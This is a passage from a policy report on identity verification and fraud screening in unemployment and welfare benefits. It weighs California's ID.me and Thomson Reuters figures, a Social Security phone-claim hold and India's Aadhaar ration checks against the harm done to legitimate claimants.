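Legitimate claimants soon complained that they couldn't pay bills or buy food. In early October EDD asked the bank to unfreeze every account, without analyzing which ones were genuine. The bank refused, citing its legal duty to prevent fraud, and insisted that EDD verify each person first. An outside consultant rated 72,000 of the accounts low risk. By 10 December EDD had verified about 7,500 claimants, and it had no central record of which accounts remained frozen. When a legislator asked who was freezing the cards,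 EDD's director described the freezes as part of the bank's "fraud protection services".

EDD told the auditor that it had hired Thomson Reuters to check 9.7 million pandemic claims for the industry's standard signs of fraud (California Employment Development Department, 2021). EDD then made the larger suspension at the end of December, stopping payment on 1.4 million of them. About 150,000 of those raised questions of eligibility. Nearly all the others, which the Legislative Analyst's Office later counted as 1.1 million, raised questions of identity, and those claimants had to verify their identities through ID.me or lose their claims.

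EDD suspended 1.4 million accounts without warning. Many people found on New Year's Eve that they had lost access, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. Legislative officials told Lookout that instructions for reactivating a claim were going out about a week after the suspension. The suspensions also sent a million people to ID.me, whose video queues were already long.

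By 18 February 2021, about 409,000 of the 1.1 million claimants had verified their identities (Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*). Another 454,000 had never opened the email, 71,000 had given up or could not verify, and 10,000 were partway through. EDD classed 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. At least 600,000 claims eventually turned out to be legitimate, and those claimants typically went several weeks without benefits.

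In a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Thomson Reuters, EPIC (2024) used these figures to put the tool's accuracy at 46 per cent. That is the highest possible value for the quantity in the formula above, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, because it assumes that everyone who failed to verify was committing fraud. The 67,000 claims that EDD had classed as known or suspected fraud by February made up only 6 per cent of flagged claims. The true share probably lies between the two, but nobody can say where because so many emails went unopened.

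The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. The tool flagged 600,000 of at most 9.7 million legitimate claims, so *f* was at least 6 per cent, a little worse than in the worked example. Fraud was so common that the flags should still have been fairly reliable. One likely reason they weren't is that EDD had already stopped 1.6 million suspicious claims by other means. Each round of screening removes the most obvious fraud, so the next round has a lower fraud rate.

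EDD could fairly argue that a warning would have let criminals go on collecting. The Legislative Analyst's Office proposed a three-week grace period. At EDD's average weekly benefit of $282, before federal supplements, those weeks would have cost roughly $420 million if all 500,000 unverified claims had been fraudulent and still drawing money. Stopping 600,000 legitimate claims for three weeks withheld about $510 million from people who were entitled to it. Both figures are too high, since some claimants had already used up their benefits. The sums are also not equivalent, because EDD normally pays the missed weeks once it confirms an identity, while thieves rarely give money back. A careful agency might still have chosen to stop payment at once, but it would have needed to send the instructions the same day and have enough staff ready to verify people, and EDD did neither.

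EDD also counted a claim as fraud if the claimant did not respond to a request for proof of identity, although some claimants had no benefits left to collect and others had tried unsuccessfully to send in documents. Using this method, it estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the regular state programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the real figure might be as little as $100 million.

Claims about how much the screening saved rest on the same assumption. In February 2022 EDD's new director, Nancy Farias, told legislators that the state had stopped $120 billion of attempted fraud in two years (KPBS (2022)). Thomson Reuters credited its own technology with preventing $60 billion, according to Miller. The state auditor's estimate for the first ten months of the pandemic was $12.8 billion, and EDD's first estimate of the same amount was $7 billion. When Farias testified, the Legislative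 Analyst's Office was urging lawmakers not to fund the software's continued use, arguing that much of the fraud prevention had done more harm than good.

California kept the Thomson Reuters tool, and by 2023 its Employment Development Department (EDD) was using it to cross-check new claims (EDD, *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report*, 2023). This is a better use of the tool, because a false alarm on a new claim delays the first payment but does not cut off income someone already relies on. The tool's performance on new claims is harder to judge, because EDD keeps confidential part of the points system it uses to assess its tools (EDD, *Fraud Tools Assessment*).

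### Social Security's hold on telephone claims

The Social Security Administration introduced a similar screen in 2025, in a programme with far less fraud. Less than 1 per cent of its benefit payments are improper, and about 3 per cent of that amount is fraud, according to AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, so fraud is less than 0.03 per cent of the money paid. If new claims had a similar rate, even with a tool that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of legitimate claims, about one in forty flagged claims would be fraudulent.

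Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer at Elon Musk's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, told Fox News that 40 per cent of the calls to change bank details came from fraudsters, according to *DOGE said 40% of the Social Security Administration's calls were 'fraudulent'* (Ivanova, 2025). The Social Security Administration itself said that about 40 per cent of direct-deposit fraud involved a phone call. The share of calls that are fraudulent can be far smaller than the share of fraud that involves calls. If 100 thieves try to divert payments, 40 of them by phone, while 50,000 people phone about their bank details, phone calls account for 40 per cent of the fraud, but fewer than one call in 1,000 is fraudulent.

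In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop taking benefit claims by phone, then backed down after an outcry. From 14 April it instead ran an anti-fraud check on telephone claims. The software looked for "patterns and anomalies" in a person's account, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity at an office (ThinkAdvisor, *Social Security Flips Again on Phone Claims*, 2025). The agency expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, or 1.6 per cent (Nawrocki, *Social Security Unveils New Anti-Fraud Controls*, 2025).

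Staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days while the analysis ran. In a memo of 9 May 2025, which the Social Security Administration (2026) later released, officials wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25 per cent, as new retirement claims were reaching record levels. They reported that none of the flagged cases had shown a high probability of fraud and recommended ending the hold.

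Government Executive (2025) reported slightly different figures from another internal document from that month. Two claims out of more than 110,000 had a high probability of fraud, and the tool had flagged fewer than 1 per cent as even potentially fraudulent. The two documents may date from different days or use different definitions. Either count supports the same decision, since the second still amounts to one likely fraud for every 55,000 claims held.

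Most of the harm came from the three-day hold that the Social Security Administration placed on everyone in order to run the fraud check. More than 100,000 people waited, while perhaps 1,000 came under suspicion. False alarms were few, but the false-alarm rate does not measure harm from delays. In mid-May, after the press reports, the agency dropped the hold and said it would refine the software to flag only the most likely cases of fraud (Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*).

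The agency made a stronger case for its checks on people who phoned to change their bank details. Between 29 March and 26 April, these checks flagged about 20,000 Social Security numbers after a caller failed a security test, and the agency estimated that they saved $19.9 million. The phone is an obvious way to try to redirect someone else's monthly payment. The agency had seen more allegations of this since 2023, and its inspector general had recommended tighter controls as early as 2012. The fraud rate among these calls is therefore probably well above the rate among new claims.

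The evidence for the savings figure is weaker than the case for having the checks. The agency relied mainly on the fact that up to 72 per cent of the people it flagged did not try again, which a spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts "may not have been legitimate". Some of these people were surely thieves, but others may have been pensioners who failed a security question and gave up, and the agency had no figures to distinguish the two groups. At least 28 per cent of those flagged, or some 5,600 people, did resubmit, and few thieves would have done so.

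In California, EDD had also treated claimants' silence as a sign of fraud. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested the opposite test, in which the government would stop payments and listen for complaints, because "whoever screams is the one stealing". If both rules were applied, every claimant whose payment stopped would be considered fraudulent, whether or not she complained.

### What state agencies reported in 2026

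*State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) provides the most recent broad evidence. Evermore and Parker surveyed state unemployment agencies in early 2026 for the National Academy of Social Insurance. They invited all 53 agencies, including those of some territories, and received valid responses from 34.

Many of the agencies said they now flag most suspected fraud before paying anything. That is a large improvement on 2020, when California was finding thieves after paying them billions. Most states said that criminals posing as claimants or employers commit most of the fraud, yet these criminals received only a small part of states' overpayments. Screening and identity checks together seem to be stopping many impostors, although the survey can't separate their effects.

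Claim volumes have settled, but agencies also said attempted fraud has not returned to its pattern before the pandemic. States described automated filing, fake employers and attacks on existing claimants' accounts. If they are right, the fraud rate in an ordinary week is now higher than the 2019 figures suggest, and a flagged claim is more likely to be fraudulent than it would have been then. Evermore and Parker published early findings without exact shares, so no one can use the states' experience in the formula.

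Another weakness of the survey's main measure is that it relies on agencies' own counts of suspected fraud, so a legitimate claim that a state flags before payment can count as fraud caught early. An agency whose tool flags too many legitimate claims could look like one of the most successful.

Agencies acknowledged the false alarms and said they were looking for ways to improve their software. Their more immediate difficulty was manual review, because a person must examine every flagged claim. Several states warned that better detection slows legitimate payments unless they hire more reviewers. In the table above, at a fraud rate of 1 per cent, 495 of the 585 flagged claims would be legitimate, and each of those claimants would wait for money until a reviewer reached their file.

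## How many people are stopped, and how much fraud

A 2021 state law requires California's Employment Development Department (EDD) to report every year on how well its anti-fraud tools work. The reports give the number of people who start ID.me's identity check, pass it, fail it or give up. Readers can use these numbers to compare, at least roughly, how many people an identity check stops with how much fraud it prevents.

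### California's figures for 2024

From January to September 2024, 1,152,943 unemployment claimants started ID.me's identity check, according to the California Employment Development Department (EDD). ID.me verified 1,005,984 of them. Another 72,707 failed, and 67,224 abandoned the check, which EDD defines as declining to continue after ID.me has offered a way to do so. EDD counted the remaining 7,028 as prevented fraud.

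The four groups add up to the total, so nobody is in two of them. Altogether, 139,931 people failed or gave up without EDD counting them as fraudsters, about 20 for each suspected fraudster whom ID.me blocked. In California's disability insurance programme, the ratio was 24 to one. Doctors and others who certify disability claims must also verify their identity, and of the 7,865 who started, 31 per cent failed or gave up.

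The 139,931 people included some impostors who left when ID.me asked for a selfie. Some genuine claimants will have passed on a later attempt, or applied by phone or on paper, and a few probably found work. Nobody followed them up. EDD admits that it has no information about claimants who abandon the check, because they leave its website for ID.me's and don't return.

The published pass rate of 87 per cent overstates how often new users pass. EDD lists 647,928 of the successful claimants as "pre-verified", presumably because they already had an ID.me credential. Of the other 505,015 people, who had to go through the check, 71 per cent passed, 14 per cent failed and 13 per cent gave up. The failure rate is similar to that in the Clarkson study, where most products rejected 10 to 16 per cent of genuine people, although ID.me's failures include impostors and its users could ask for a trusted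 referee.

The referees' results give some idea of how many of the people who failed verification were genuine. In the first 11 months of 2023, referees verified 88,728 unemployment claimants, while 37,271 others tried a referee and still failed, according to the California Employment Development Department. That is a pass rate of 70 per cent. If the same share of the 123,773 people who failed without trying a referee were genuine, that group included about 87,000 genuine claimants. The real number is probably lower, because a thief has more reason than a genuine claimant to avoid a video call, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

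### How the count of fraud changed

EDD's reports cover three periods, and the count of prevented fraud shrank much faster than the number of people using the service:

| Unemployment claims | Oct 2020–Dec 2022 | Jan–Nov 2023 | Jan–Sep 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the check | 7,819,761 | 692,944 | 1,152,943 |
| Verified | 4,098,292 | 478,076 | 1,005,984 |
| Failed | 2,624,336 | 161,044 | 72,707 |
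| Abandoned | 1,097,133 | 50,678 | 67,224 |
| Prevented fraud | 2,638,764 | 78,247 | 7,028 |
| Others who failed or gave up, per suspected fraudster | 0.4 | 1.7 | 19.9 |

For 2024, EDD listed suspected fraudsters as a separate group. In the earlier periods, they are also counted among the people who failed or gave up, so the ratio in the last row is calculated after subtracting them from that group.

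In the first period, 3,721,469 people, nearly half of those who started, did not get through verification. ID.me, which supplied the data for the California Employment Development Department, classified 71 per cent of them as prevented fraud. Its fraud count is 14,428 higher than the number who failed verification, so it must have included at least that many people who had given up.

ID.me based its estimate on signs such as synthetic identities, personal details that appeared more than once, fraud flags from its suppliers, and thieves tricking victims into completing the check for them. None of these signs proves fraud. If a thief has already used a woman's Social Security number, her own application may look like the duplicate when she loses her job.

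The count fell from about 7,100 a month in 2023 to 780 a month in 2024, although EDD described the method in almost the same words both times. Some of the fall may be real, but ID.me or EDD probably also began to count more narrowly. Claims that EDD's own staff stopped through identity checks fell by only about a fifth, from roughly 6,100 a month to 4,900. ID.me estimated that 37 per cent of the people who did not get through in 2023 were fraudsters. At that rate, there would have been fewer than two other dropouts per fraudster in 2024, instead of 20.

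The pass rate for people who were not pre-verified rose only slightly, from 69 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024. The overall 2024 rate was 87 per cent, but it includes a pre-verified group that is absent from the 2023 figures, so the two years' overall rates are not comparable.

### The $125 billion claim

California officials have said since 2022 that the state blocked $125 billion of unemployment fraud during the pandemic, but they have credited different tools. The Governor's Office credited ID.me and Thomson Reuters together in *EDD Recovers $1.1 Billion in Unemployment Insurance Funds* (2022). In an announcement that year, EDD credited its new anti-fraud measures as a whole. By late 2026, EDD's website credited ID.me alone with preventing "more than $125 billion" of fraud.

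EDD's own estimate of the fraud prevented from 2020 to 2022 is about $43 billion, roughly a third of the claimed amount. In a table that it described as covering ID.me, Thomson Reuters and its internal checks, EDD listed $27.2 billion for 2020, $14.8 billion for 2021 and $0.9 billion for 2022.

The table also leaves out ID.me, despite its description. For 2020, Thomson Reuters accounts for 703,378 blocked claims, EDD's own identity checks for 2,170,418, and matches with prison and similar records for 793. These add up to 2,874,589, which is EDD's total for all tools. The figures for the other two years also add up to EDD's totals. EDD probably couldn't put a dollar value on ID.me's share, because people who fail the check never file a claim and so have no benefit amount on record.

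The $43 billion covers 3.96 million claims, about $10,900 each on average. At that average, a rough estimate for ID.me's 2.64 million suspected fraudsters is $29 billion. Even if all 3.7 million people who did not get through were fraudsters, the total would be about $40 billion. To reach $125 billion, each suspected fraudster would have had to collect more than $47,000.

The $43 billion figure is probably too high. More than half of it comes from identity checks by the California Employment Development Department (EDD), which has counted claimants as fraudsters for not answering a request for proof of identity. In its report on 2021, however, EDD classed $60 million paid to such people as "non-fraud overpayments", because staff had too little information to decide whether their claims were legitimate.

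EDD valued blocked claims by multiplying an average weekly benefit by an average number of weeks, as it explained in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*. This method assumes that every blocked thief would otherwise have collected benefits for the usual length of time. But a gang that tries 500 stolen names may have the phones and addresses to collect on only 50, and other controls would have stopped some of those. So an accurate total of attempted fraud can far exceed what the state would have lost.

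State officials say California paid at least $20 billion in fraudulent benefits, more than 11 per cent of all benefits paid since the start of the pandemic (FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California’s unemployment fraud reaches at least $20 billion*). Total benefits were therefore about $180 billion, so if ID.me really prevented $125 billion of losses, the state would otherwise have paid out about 70 per cent more than it did.

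### What happened to payments

A better way to measure savings is to compare payments before and after a state introduces identity checks. In *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (2024), Khetan, Leder-Luis, Wang and Zhou did this with 35 million debit card transactions. They used machine learning to group the cards by how suspicious their activity looked. States adopted identity verification at different times in 2020 and 2021, so the researchers could compare changes in payments over the same period in states that had and had not adopted it. Verification cut payments to suspicious cards by 27 per cent and left other cards largely unaffected.

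This is good evidence that the checks stopped real fraud, and it does not depend on a vendor's or an agency's opinion of who was a thief. It also suggests that California saved much less than it claims. If checks cut fraudulent payments by 27 per cent and $20 billion still got through, they prevented about $7 billion, and California claims 17 times that. The $7 billion is a crude estimate, because the 27 per cent is an average across states and California paid much of the $20 billion before it began using ID.me. Correcting for the late start would make the estimate smaller.

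The finding about other cards is reassuring, but it does not show how many genuine claimants lost out, because card data leave out anyone who gave up before receiving a card. Their lost claims could show up only as lower total payments, and the large swings in unemployment in those years might easily hide that drop. The machine-made groups are also only a rough guide to fraud, because a genuine claimant who withdraws all her money at once may look suspicious.

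### The experiment in Jharkhand

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of identity checks on American unemployment claimants. The closest experiment took place in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the government introduced biometric checks for subsidised food. The food programme covers about 800 million people nationally and distributes monthly rations through local dealers. Before collecting rations, someone from each household had to verify their identity against Aadhaar, the national database of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs.

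*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied this change and the reforms that followed it. The experiment covered 132 blocks, administrative areas below the district. In early 2017 the 87 treatment blocks already required the biometric check and the other 45 did not yet, so comparing the two groups showed the effect of the check alone.

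The identity check did not reduce leakage, the gap between the food the government supplied to dealers and the food households received. It made rations more trouble to collect and cut off some genuine households, especially vulnerable ones. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors called this "pain without gain", the same conclusion they had reached in an earlier survey.

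Impostors were not the main problem, since at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. Leakage was about 20 per cent in the blocks without fingerprint checks, and much of it came from dealers giving real customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint check does not prevent.

The government then used the new digital records in a second reform, called reconciliation. If a dealer's records showed undistributed grain, the state deducted that amount from the dealer's next delivery. The policy began in July 2017 and included stock that dealers should have accumulated in earlier months, though they had already disposed of much of it. Deliveries in the treatment blocks fell by about 38 per cent on average, and households bore about half of the reduction. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in those blocks received nothing. The state suspended the policy within four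 months.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar concluded that this second reform reduced corruption, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. They argued that biometric records made reconciliation possible, and that reconciliation might have worked without harming households if dealers had started with a clean slate. Drèze and his co-authors replied that the reduction was brief and mostly recovered earlier losses, and that the evidence for it came from a before-and-after comparison instead of the randomised experiment.

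The critics have the better case on the check itself, because the randomised comparison found no gain. It is unclear whether reconciliation could have worked under better conditions. The result also does not apply directly to the United States, where impostors were stealing billions in 2020 and an identity check had much more fraud to catch. It applies better to programmes where identity fraud is already rare.

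In 2017 Jharkhand cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, and listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements. The Jharkhand researchers surveyed households and found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real people, who tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes. California has made no similar check. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died after prolonged hunger in September 2017, belonged to one of the families that lost their cards.

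### Who bears the burden

Donald Moynihan, the policy professor who criticised the 2026 executive order, and the sociologist Pamela Herd are known for their work on administrative burden, the difficulties people face in dealing with government. They divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. These categories help explain why the same identity check can be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

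Claimants have to find out, among other things, which documents to use, that a referee exists, and whether the request is genuine. EDD warned claimants about fraudulent text messages while sending them to a private company's website that asked for a licence and a photograph of their face. Some of the 454,000 people who never opened EDD's email about verification in early 2021 may have been cautious rather than dishonest.

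Compliance costs are the time, equipment and paperwork that verification requires. EDD noted in its assessment that some parts of California lacked the broadband needed for a video call with a referee, and that waits for these calls averaged 76 minutes in early 2022 before falling to about three minutes. Psychological costs include the stress of being suspected and the worry about handing over a face scan.

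These burdens fall unevenly. The worker advocacy group NELP (2023) argues that verification systems rest on assumptions about language, credit history, digital skills, access to technology and appearance that best fit well-paid, English-speaking white workers. A salaried manager with a new phone may finish in five minutes, while a farm worker who shares a phone and reads little English may need a day off to get help, losing a day's benefits or pay. EDD's reports give no breakdown by age, race, language or disability, so readers cannot tell from them how large the differences are.

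An identity check works best when it takes more effort for a thief than for a genuine claimant, but some requirements are harder on the claimant. A claimant has to learn the process for a single claim, while a gang learns it once and uses it for hundreds of stolen names. Confusing instructions and badly designed websites therefore burden honest people more. A requirement that a thief must meet again for every name, such as showing a different live face, is a better deterrent, as long as the name's real owner can meet it easily.

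The timing of the check also matters. Of 19 state agencies that had required everyone to verify with ID.me, seven put the requirement before the application, so people could not start a claim until they had passed (Digital Government Hub, *UI Dataset Analysis*, 2023). Another seven put it during the application, one put it after submission, and the timing at the other four was unclear. Researchers outside the agencies can't tell from the websites how many people the check stops. Digital Government Hub's *Account Creation and Identity Proofing in Online UI Applications* (2024) records where each state asked for proof of identity, but its researchers could not see what happened when the check failed.

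### The people whose identities are stolen

Identity checks burden honest applicants, but impostors also harm the people whose names they use. A victim may first learn of the theft from a tax form listing benefits she never received, and then has to persuade the state and the tax authorities that the income was not hers. If she loses her job while the thief's claim is open, her own claim may stall. Her employer may also ask why she applied for unemployment benefits while still working.

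There is little information on how many people were victims of identity theft. California set up a call centre for victims with questions about the tax form, which had answered 24,000 calls by June 2022. That is a poor estimate of the number of victims, since some people call several times and others never call. Criminal cases suggest that each thief had many victims. In 2021, EDD was investigating 452 identity theft cases involving $180 million in potentially fraudulent payments. If these claims were worth as much on average as the ones EDD blocked, there were more than 30 stolen names per case.

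By 2026 California's Employment Development Department had recovered $5.9 billion of stolen pandemic funds, less than a third of the $20 billion minimum estimate of the theft. Genuine claimants can be paid later for the weeks they missed, but a late payment does not undo an eviction, and many people who gave up probably never received one.

Stricter checks can also harm people whose data has already been stolen. When an employer reports a data breach, EDD stops payment on active claims that use the stolen Social Security numbers until it has confirmed who filed them. This prevents theft, but it also delays payment to genuine claimants. A better identity check would protect them from thieves and release their benefits sooner.

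CalMatters (2023) concluded that California failed on both counts, losing tens of billions of dollars to fraud while workers lost their homes or financial stability. Elaine Howle, the former state auditor, compared the agency to a pendulum that first let fraud in and then froze everyone's accounts. The two harms are not a simple trade-off, since a badly run agency can increase both.

### Weighing fraud stopped against benefits lost

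A simple calculation for 2024 shows how much depends on the people nobody followed up. Let *g* be the share of the 139,931 dropouts who were genuine, entitled claimants and never received their benefits. Let *d* be the share who were impostors, deterred by ID.me but missing from its fraud count. Suppose that a stolen claim and a lost genuine claim are worth the same on average. The check then kept more money from genuine claimants than from thieves if:

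*g* × 139,931 > 7,028 + *d* × 139,931

Dividing by 139,931 gives *g* > 0.05 + *d*. If ID.me's fraud count was complete, *d* is zero, and the check denied more in benefits than it stopped in fraud if more than one dropout in 20 was a genuine claimant who went unpaid. If 20 per cent of the dropouts were uncounted impostors, the break-even share of genuine, unpaid claimants rises to 25 per cent. If half were uncounted impostors, the check stopped more in fraud than it denied in benefits, even if all the other dropouts were genuine and went unpaid.

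EDD valued the claims its own staff stopped through identity checks in 2024 at about $3,400 each. At that value, the claims of ID.me's 7,028 suspected fraudsters would total about $24 million. The claims of uncounted impostors could total many times that amount, as could those of genuine people who gave up, so the published fraud count is almost no help in judging whether the check was worthwhile.

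The equal weighting is also debatable. A few hundred dollars a week matters more to someone without wages than to a state budget, which is a reason to give lost benefits extra weight. But every stolen claim also harms the person whose identity was used, and a state that stopped checking would soon attract more thieves, as happened in 2020. The calculation covers only the people the check stopped in 2024, so it cannot predict how many impostors would have applied without it.

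The case for checking identities was much stronger in the pandemic years than it is now. If ID.me's classification for October 2020 to December 2022 was even roughly right, the company stopped more than two thieves for every other person who failed or gave up. The classification would have to be badly wrong for the harm to genuine claimants to have outweighed the thefts prevented. EDD reports that criminal fraud has fallen below 0.2 per cent, and that all its tools together blocked $359.5 million of attempted fraud in the year to March 2026. With fraud lower, the same burden is harder to justify without evidence about who drops out.

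### What agencies would need to measure

Agencies could make the comparison fairly with records they already hold and some modest surveys. A full assessment of an identity check needs four counts: genuine people admitted, genuine people stopped, impostors admitted and impostors stopped. EDD set out to produce these counts, known as a confusion matrix, by comparing each tool's output with its own final decision on the claim. The consultants found that they had too little information from ID.me to do this for the company's tool. In September 2022 EDD instead assessed ID.me against the IAL2 standard and declared the result satisfactory. Compliance with the standard does not establish how many genuine people fail the check, as Login.gov's certification also showed.

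The most important missing number is how many of the people who fail or give up are genuine applicants, and a follow-up could estimate it. An agency could write to a random sample, offer them an easy way to prove who they are, and ask what happened. It could also check their Social Security numbers against employers' wage reports. If someone's wages stopped shortly before the attempted claim, the applicant was probably genuine; if the wages continued, the applicant was more likely to be an impostor using the name of someone still at work. This method would misjudge some people, such as the self-employed, but it would be far better than assuming that everyone who gave up was a fraudster.

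Having staff review flagged claims can considerably change estimates of fraud. In 2021 EDD matched claims with prison records, a test that sounds close to conclusive, but when staff decided the cases it flagged as potentially fraudulent, they disqualified only half.

An agency could estimate how many impostors get through by independently re-verifying a sample of people who passed the check. EDD already reviews a random sample of regular unemployment claims for improper payments, as federal rules require. That review can't cover people whom ID.me stopped before they could file, so an agency would need to sample them separately.

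An agency can run an experiment when it changes vendors. EDD planned to move 10 per cent of unemployment customers to a new verification product from Socure before extending it to everyone. If it had chosen those customers at random, it could have compared the two groups on how many people received benefits, how long they waited, and how many thefts were later discovered. The new product runs inside EDD's own website, so the agency should now be able to see where people give up. In 2026 EDD announced that more than 415,000 customers had verified successfully through Socure, but did not say how many had tried.

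Agencies would also have to count people instead of attempts, separate those who already had a credential, and report how long each group took. They should break the results down by age, race, language, disability and type of phone, because a small average loss can hide a large one among the poorest people. For identity theft, they would need to record how many people had benefits paid in their names, how long it took to correct their tax records, and how many had their own claims delayed. They should estimate prevented fraud from changes in payments, as in the debit card study, instead of multiplying the number of failed attempts by an average benefit.

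## What a rejected person can do: second routes, notice and appeals

If the software rejects a claimant, she can prove her identity another way or appeal the rejection. Proving it another way is usually quicker, because it requires only someone with the authority to look at her documents. She can appeal only if she has received a decision, and many people who fail an identity check never receive one.

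### Trusted referees

The usual second route is a video call with a trusted referee. Under NIST's 2025 guidelines, referees have extra training so that they can decide cases that don't fit the rules, as when an applicant lacks the usual documents or her licence shows a former surname. Proofing agents, who attend ordinary identity checks, make only limited decisions, such as whether a card looks altered.

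A referee without that discretion adds little to what the software does. ABC30's *Expired driver's license costs CA woman EDD benefits, despite statewide renewal exemption* describes a woman named Green, whose account was among the 1.4 million that California suspended at the end of 2020. She waited 20 hours for a live interview with ID.me, then lost her benefits because her driver's licence had expired. She recalled also offering her birth certificate and Social Security documents.

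California's annual reports show how referees' decisions turn out, but two of the tables have labelling errors. The report on 2020 to 2022 has 82 per cent of verified claimants using a referee. That can't be right, because ID.me told Congress that only 10 to 15 per cent of verifications took any route other than self-service. In the 2023 report, which the California Employment Development Department labelled clearly, the share was 18.6 per cent. The earlier table almost certainly has its two columns the wrong way round. The 2024 table divides newly verified claimants into people who did not attempt a referee and people who used self-service, which should be the same group. The smaller group presumably used a referee. With those corrections, the figures for unemployment claimants are:

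| | Oct 2020–Dec 2022 | Jan–Nov 2023 | Jan–Sep 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by a referee | 736,567 | 88,728 | 59,025 |
| Tried a referee and failed | 924,628 | 37,271 | 26,389 |
| Referee pass rate | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| Failed without trying a referee | 1,699,708 | 123,773 | 46,318 |
| Share of all failures who never tried one | 65% | 77% | 64% |

Referees rejected more than half of the people they saw during the pandemic, probably because many were thieves. Since then they have approved about seven in ten. But most people who failed never spoke to a referee, even in 2023, when the wait had fallen to about three minutes. Some were surely thieves avoiding the camera. Others may have lacked the broadband for a video call or not known they could ask for one.

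Claimants who avoid the process also risk being suspected of fraud. The Oregon Employment Department's *ID.me training follow up* (2021) warned staff that fraudsters "will use any excuse possible to avoid it". It treated being under 18 and having no internet-connected device that could take photos or videos as legitimate barriers. Staff had to judge which claimants faced a real barrier, often with little evidence beyond the claimant's word.

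### Post offices, paper claims and field offices

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Additional American Rescue Plan Act (ARPA) Funding and Support for States* (2023) requires states that use identity proofing to offer a non-digital alternative. It suggests in-person checks at American Job Centers, which are publicly funded offices that help people look for work. By August 2024, 14 states had used the department's post office and Login.gov checks for more than 389,000 claimants (U.S. Department of Labor, 2024). After fires destroyed thousands of buildings in Hawaii in August 2023, the department set up both services there within days, and nearly 33,000 people used them.

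The post office route has since become less useful to people who struggle online. It used to be a separate service, but under the U.S. Department of Labor's 2026 offer, a claimant must first create a Login.gov account with an email address and a password, set up a second login factor and pass an online check of some personal details to get the barcode that a post office needs. A claimant whose new surname doesn't match the records could fail the online check before reaching a clerk who would have accepted her face and licence. The department acknowledged that the post office check "will no longer constitute a non-digital option", so participating states must provide another one.

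People who claim on paper or by telephone avoid the selfie but still go through fraud screening. The California Employment Development Department uses Thomson Reuters' software to help staff assess these claims for identity fraud. People without a suitable phone can verify their identity in person, as long as they can get to an office and it is open. The U.S. Department of Labor bars states from denying benefits for any week in which the office or system the state sent the claimant to was unavailable.

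### California's sequence since August 2025

California has arranged its checks so that most claimants no longer need to upload a document. EDD's *Making Identity Verification Easier and More Accessible* (2025) describes the order:

1. Socure checks the claimant inside EDD's own website. It compares her name, address, phone number and email with outside data, and considers signals such as her device, behaviour and location.
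2. If Socure can't confirm her identity, she goes to ID.me to upload documents and take a selfie, or to join a video call.
3. If that also fails, she can apply on paper, and EDD staff review the case by hand.

In June 2026 EDD extended the system from a pilot group of unemployment claimants to everyone claiming unemployment, disability or family leave benefits online. EDD reports that over 80 per cent of customers verify within seconds. In 2025 it had expected to send only a small number of people on to ID.me, but its figure means that nearly one in five could be sent there. EDD also expected the new check to be easier for people without bank accounts. It has published no breakdown that would confirm this, and Socure's first step still relies on records that these people often lack.

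EDD promises that it never denies an application automatically. Its *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* adds that no automated system makes a final eligibility decision without human oversight. These promises rule out what Michigan did, but they don't help a claimant who gives up at the ID.me step and is neither denied nor paid. In 2025 EDD said staff would review her case once she applied on paper. In 2026 it said staff review the information of anyone who can't complete the online checks, but it didn't say whether she has to ask for that review. The difference matters legally because a paper application is a claim that EDD has to decide.

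### When there is no decision to appeal

The Social Security Act guarantees a fair hearing to anyone whose claim for unemployment benefits a state denies. If an identity check stops someone before she can apply, the state has no claim to deny. Digital Government Hub found in 2024 that 14 of the 31 agencies requiring identity proofing asked for it before a claimant could start an application.

Suppose a hotel cleaner loses her job and fails the identity check on the state's benefits website three times. The credential provider has a record of the attempts, but the state may not have her name. Without it, the state can't write to her, so she gets no explanation and no deadline for an appeal. If she files by phone three weeks later, her benefits will normally start from that date unless the state agrees to backdate the claim.

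The U.S. Department of Labor tried to cover some of these cases in its 2021 guidance on identity verification. If a state receives an application but holds it until the applicant passes the check, the state must give her the same notice and decision as any other claimant. The guidance does not cover people who never submitted an application. The department also conceded that states had no way to report denials they made before a claim entered their systems, so federal statistics missed those people too.

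The U.S. Department of Labor's *National Identity (ID) Verification Offering (NIDVO)* (2025) required states using the department's Login.gov and post office checks to report every person they referred, whether or not the person finished the check. These reports would have provided better data, but the department dropped the requirement in April 2025.

The Constitution may offer less protection at this stage too. The Supreme Court has long treated benefits that someone already receives as property protected by the due process clause. But it noted in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held the same for applicants. Several federal appeals courts have since protected applicants who meet a programme's legal conditions. A person who never managed to apply would have to persuade a court that she counts as an applicant.

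A rejected claimant may have a better argument under the Social Security Act, which requires states to run their programmes in a way reasonably calculated to pay benefits in full "when due". The U.S. Department of Labor interpreted this in *Equitable Access in the Unemployment Insurance (UI) Program* (2023) as a duty to give everyone who wants to file enough access to do so without undue burdens. It also said states must offer more than one way to access the programme. However, this duty is a condition of the federal grant that pays for running a state's programme, and withholding the grant could make the service worse for the same claimants.

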